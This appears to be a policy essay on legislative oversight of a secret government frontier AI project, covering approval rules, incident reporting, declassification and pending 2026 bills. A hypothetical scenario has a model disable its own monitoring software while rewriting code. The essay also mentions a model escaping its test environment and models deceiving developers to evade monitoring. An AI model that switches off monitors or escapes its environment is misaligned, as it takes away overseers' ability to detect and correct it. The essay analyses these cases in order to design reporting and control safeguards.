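Forethought wants orders to military AI to pass through several officials, or to need approval from more than one senior official, possibly with a veto for judges. Stellar Wind had a similar check, the attorney general's certification, but when Comey refused to sign, Bush had his White House counsel sign instead. Bush could do this because the certification was a custom of the program rather than a legal requirement. A law could name the approvers, make any substitute signature invalid, and require the computers to reject an order unless all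 of them approve it.

The Constitution limits the rules Congress can impose. Forethought suggests that removing the project's top officials might require Congress's consent, but in 1926 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster. In 1983 it ruled that one chamber cannot veto an executive decision, which also rules out a veto by a committee. Congress can forbid a use of the AI until it passes another law allowing it, or require a court order before officials search Americans' messages. For an attack on a foreign network, it could probably require only the approval of two senior officials, both of whom the president could fire.

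An expiry date would make the president ask for permission again, as Section 702's deadline did. A two-year limit would give the committees regular leverage over an AI project. But Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2011 before many members had learned what it secretly allowed, so the project should have to publish its incident totals and any dissenting board opinions well before each renewal vote. The law should also specify who must secure the models if the project ends, since the weights would still work.

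A secret AI project needs its own declassification schedule, because under the current rules a safety report could stay secret until the technology it describes is several generations old. The project could instead release each model's safety record three years after retiring the model, withholding only the passages that the interagency appeals panel agreed to keep secret. Under a similar rule, the widows in *Reynolds* would have received the accident report long before their children were grown.

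### Would the 2026 bills bind a government laboratory?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December that would regulate frontier AI. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organizations for testing. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), published on November 19, outlines the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the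 Commerce Department's AI testing center require those companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later.

The bills provide for outside testing and a power to stop a model. Hashim and colleagues describe no provisions for cleared committee staff, audits for hidden loyalties, or declassification dates. That is understandable, since the sponsors wanted to regulate companies. Representative Scott Franklin, who cosponsored the original FRONTIER Act, said it focused only on the handful of companies building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

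The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the government lawfully used a model to shut down an enemy's power grid, the danger would not count as a catastrophic risk. The danger from an unlawful use still could count, but someone outside would have to discover it.

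A state laboratory would probably fall outside all three bills unless Congress expressly included it, because courts usually presume that a law regulating a "person" doesn't cover the federal government. Companies working as contractors might remain covered, but they could not give classified reports to a regulator whose staff the project had not cleared. The president could also immediately fire a commerce secretary who tried to block the president's own project. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules would not make up for these limits, since federal law bars most damages suits over officials' policy choices, and the state secrets privilege could end many of the remaining suits.

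The bills are still useful as drafts because Congress could extend their reporting and record-keeping duties to government laboratories in a sentence or two. The July version of FRONTIER would give developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, and three of the four kinds count even if nobody is harmed, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to report incidents and preserve the forensic records, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July, Representative Erin Houchin said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (in a statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan), an argument that applies whoever owns the model.

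### A model switches off its monitor

Suppose the Pentagon runs the project as a special access program, with engineers from several companies. In 2027, an engineer finds that the model, while rewriting some code, disabled the software that monitors it. Nobody noticed for eleven hours, and nobody was hurt. The report describes a flaw that foreign spies could exploit, so the director classifies it and restricts it to six people. He also has a budget vote in three weeks, which may give him another reason to keep the incident quiet.

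Under current law, a secret AI project may not have to tell anyone outside it that a model has misbehaved. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees of new special access programs, but no rule requires it to report a model's misbehavior to them. A separate law requires the defense secretary to report a security failure to Congress within 30 days, but only if the secretary considers it likely to cause significant harm. If the NSA ran the project, it would have to tell the intelligence committees about a "significant intelligence failure," but its own leaders would decide whether the misbehavior was one.

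The engineer's options are all slow or risky. She could challenge the classification, since officials may not classify a report to hide an error, and the agency would have 60 days to answer. She could also go to the Pentagon's inspector general, who can send the secretary an urgent report on a flagrant problem, which the secretary must pass to Congress within seven days. An ordinary finding could wait for the inspector general's next semiannual report. The law protects contractors who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this is hard to prove for AI risks whose nature and timing experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

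A private company would have less freedom than a secret government project to stay silent about a model that deceives its developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days to tell the state if a model deceives them to get around monitoring and this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. California can't impose that duty on a federal laboratory.

The table compares present law with a combination of the proposals. The steps for the first day come from Hastings-Woodhouse, and the 72 hours come from FRONTIER. The duty to tell Congress and the release date are additions, because her plan doesn't send such reports to legislators.

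| Time since discovery | Who must know now | Who would have to know under the combined rules |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Nobody outside the project | The engineer stops the model; the internal auditors and the risk team get her report |
| End of the day | Nobody outside the project | The safety board and a designated senior official; the model stays off until the board votes |
| 72 hours | Nobody outside the project | Every member of the committees that oversee the project, and their cleared specialists, whatever the report's classification |
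| One month | Congress, only if the secretary finds a security failure likely to cause significant harm | Specialists have read the logs; the board gives the committees its reasons for restarting or not |
| One year | Congress, if the inspector general learned of it and included it in a report | The public sees one monitoring failure in the annual totals |
| Three years after the model's retirement | Nobody; automatic declassification would come at the end of 2052 | The public can read the report, except for flaws that still threaten other systems |

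The director could still avoid the duty to report by writing that a software fault, not the model, had switched off the monitor. Forethought proposes systems that automatically alert courts or committees to suspicious behavior by government AI. A disabled monitor can't report its own failure, so the alert should come from a separate system, outside the director's control, that detects when the monitor stops sending signals.

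For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying CRITIC, a network that American agencies have used since 1959 to quickly alert the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar network would help in an emergency, but not if the president were the source of the problem.

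### What the safeguards would cost

Oversight would require only about 80 more people, counting five specialists for each of four committees and a board staff the size of Germany's surveillance council. Even at half a million dollars each, they would cost less than a thousandth of the $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure. But few people can both judge a frontier model and pass a background check, and the project would be trying to hire the same ones. Congress would have to pay well above normal government salaries, and some of the best candidates would still refuse.

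More readers mean more chances of a leak, but the risk looks modest if specialists work on the project's premises and never take away weights or training recipes. Leaking an unrepaired flaw could still do real harm, so the 72-hour notice could describe what happened without explaining how to reproduce it, and specialists could read the details on site.

Delay is the strongest objection. If the board took two weeks at each of the first three checkpoints, its reviews would take six weeks for every major model, although some of that time would overlap with testing that a careful project would do anyway. Officials would resent even that delay during a real race. Forethought accepts that safeguards could slow the adoption of AI, and favors those that reduce capability only a little, because protecting a democracy is useless if it then loses to a foreign rival. Fast review of routine steps would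 help, and so would a short emergency waiver that expired unless the board approved it. Stellar Wind shows the danger of letting the president extend such a waiver.

Saboteurs could also abuse a rule that lets any engineer stop a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse would require increasingly senior approval to extend a pause beyond the first hour. A hostile insider could still interrupt training repeatedly, but managers would know who had ordered each pause.

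### What the rules can't do

A president who was willing to break these laws could order the director not to report the incident, fire the board, and tell the Justice Department to defend both decisions. A judge found that Trump had broken the law when he fired inspectors general, but didn't reinstate them. Congress could cut off the money. Spending without an appropriation is a crime, but the Justice Department would have to prosecute it, and it has apparently never brought such a case. Cutting off the money would work best early, because a finished model costs far less to run than it cost to train. Removing a president takes two thirds of the Senate, so 34 loyal senators could prevent it.

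Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It still expects them to reduce the risk, because a leader might attempt a takeover only after noticing an easy opportunity, and because others would resist the removal of protections that place little burden on them. This reasoning is plausible for a president who drifts toward abuse, but less reassuring for one who takes office with a plan and a Congress that supports it.

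Some rules depend less on the president's cooperation than others. Officials can ignore a duty to report, but if the computers reject any order that lacks two approvals, someone has to change the system to get around the rule, and several people will probably notice. If the project automated the system's maintenance, there might be nobody left to notice. Congress could require that only human engineers change the approval system or install new models, and could protect their right to refuse.
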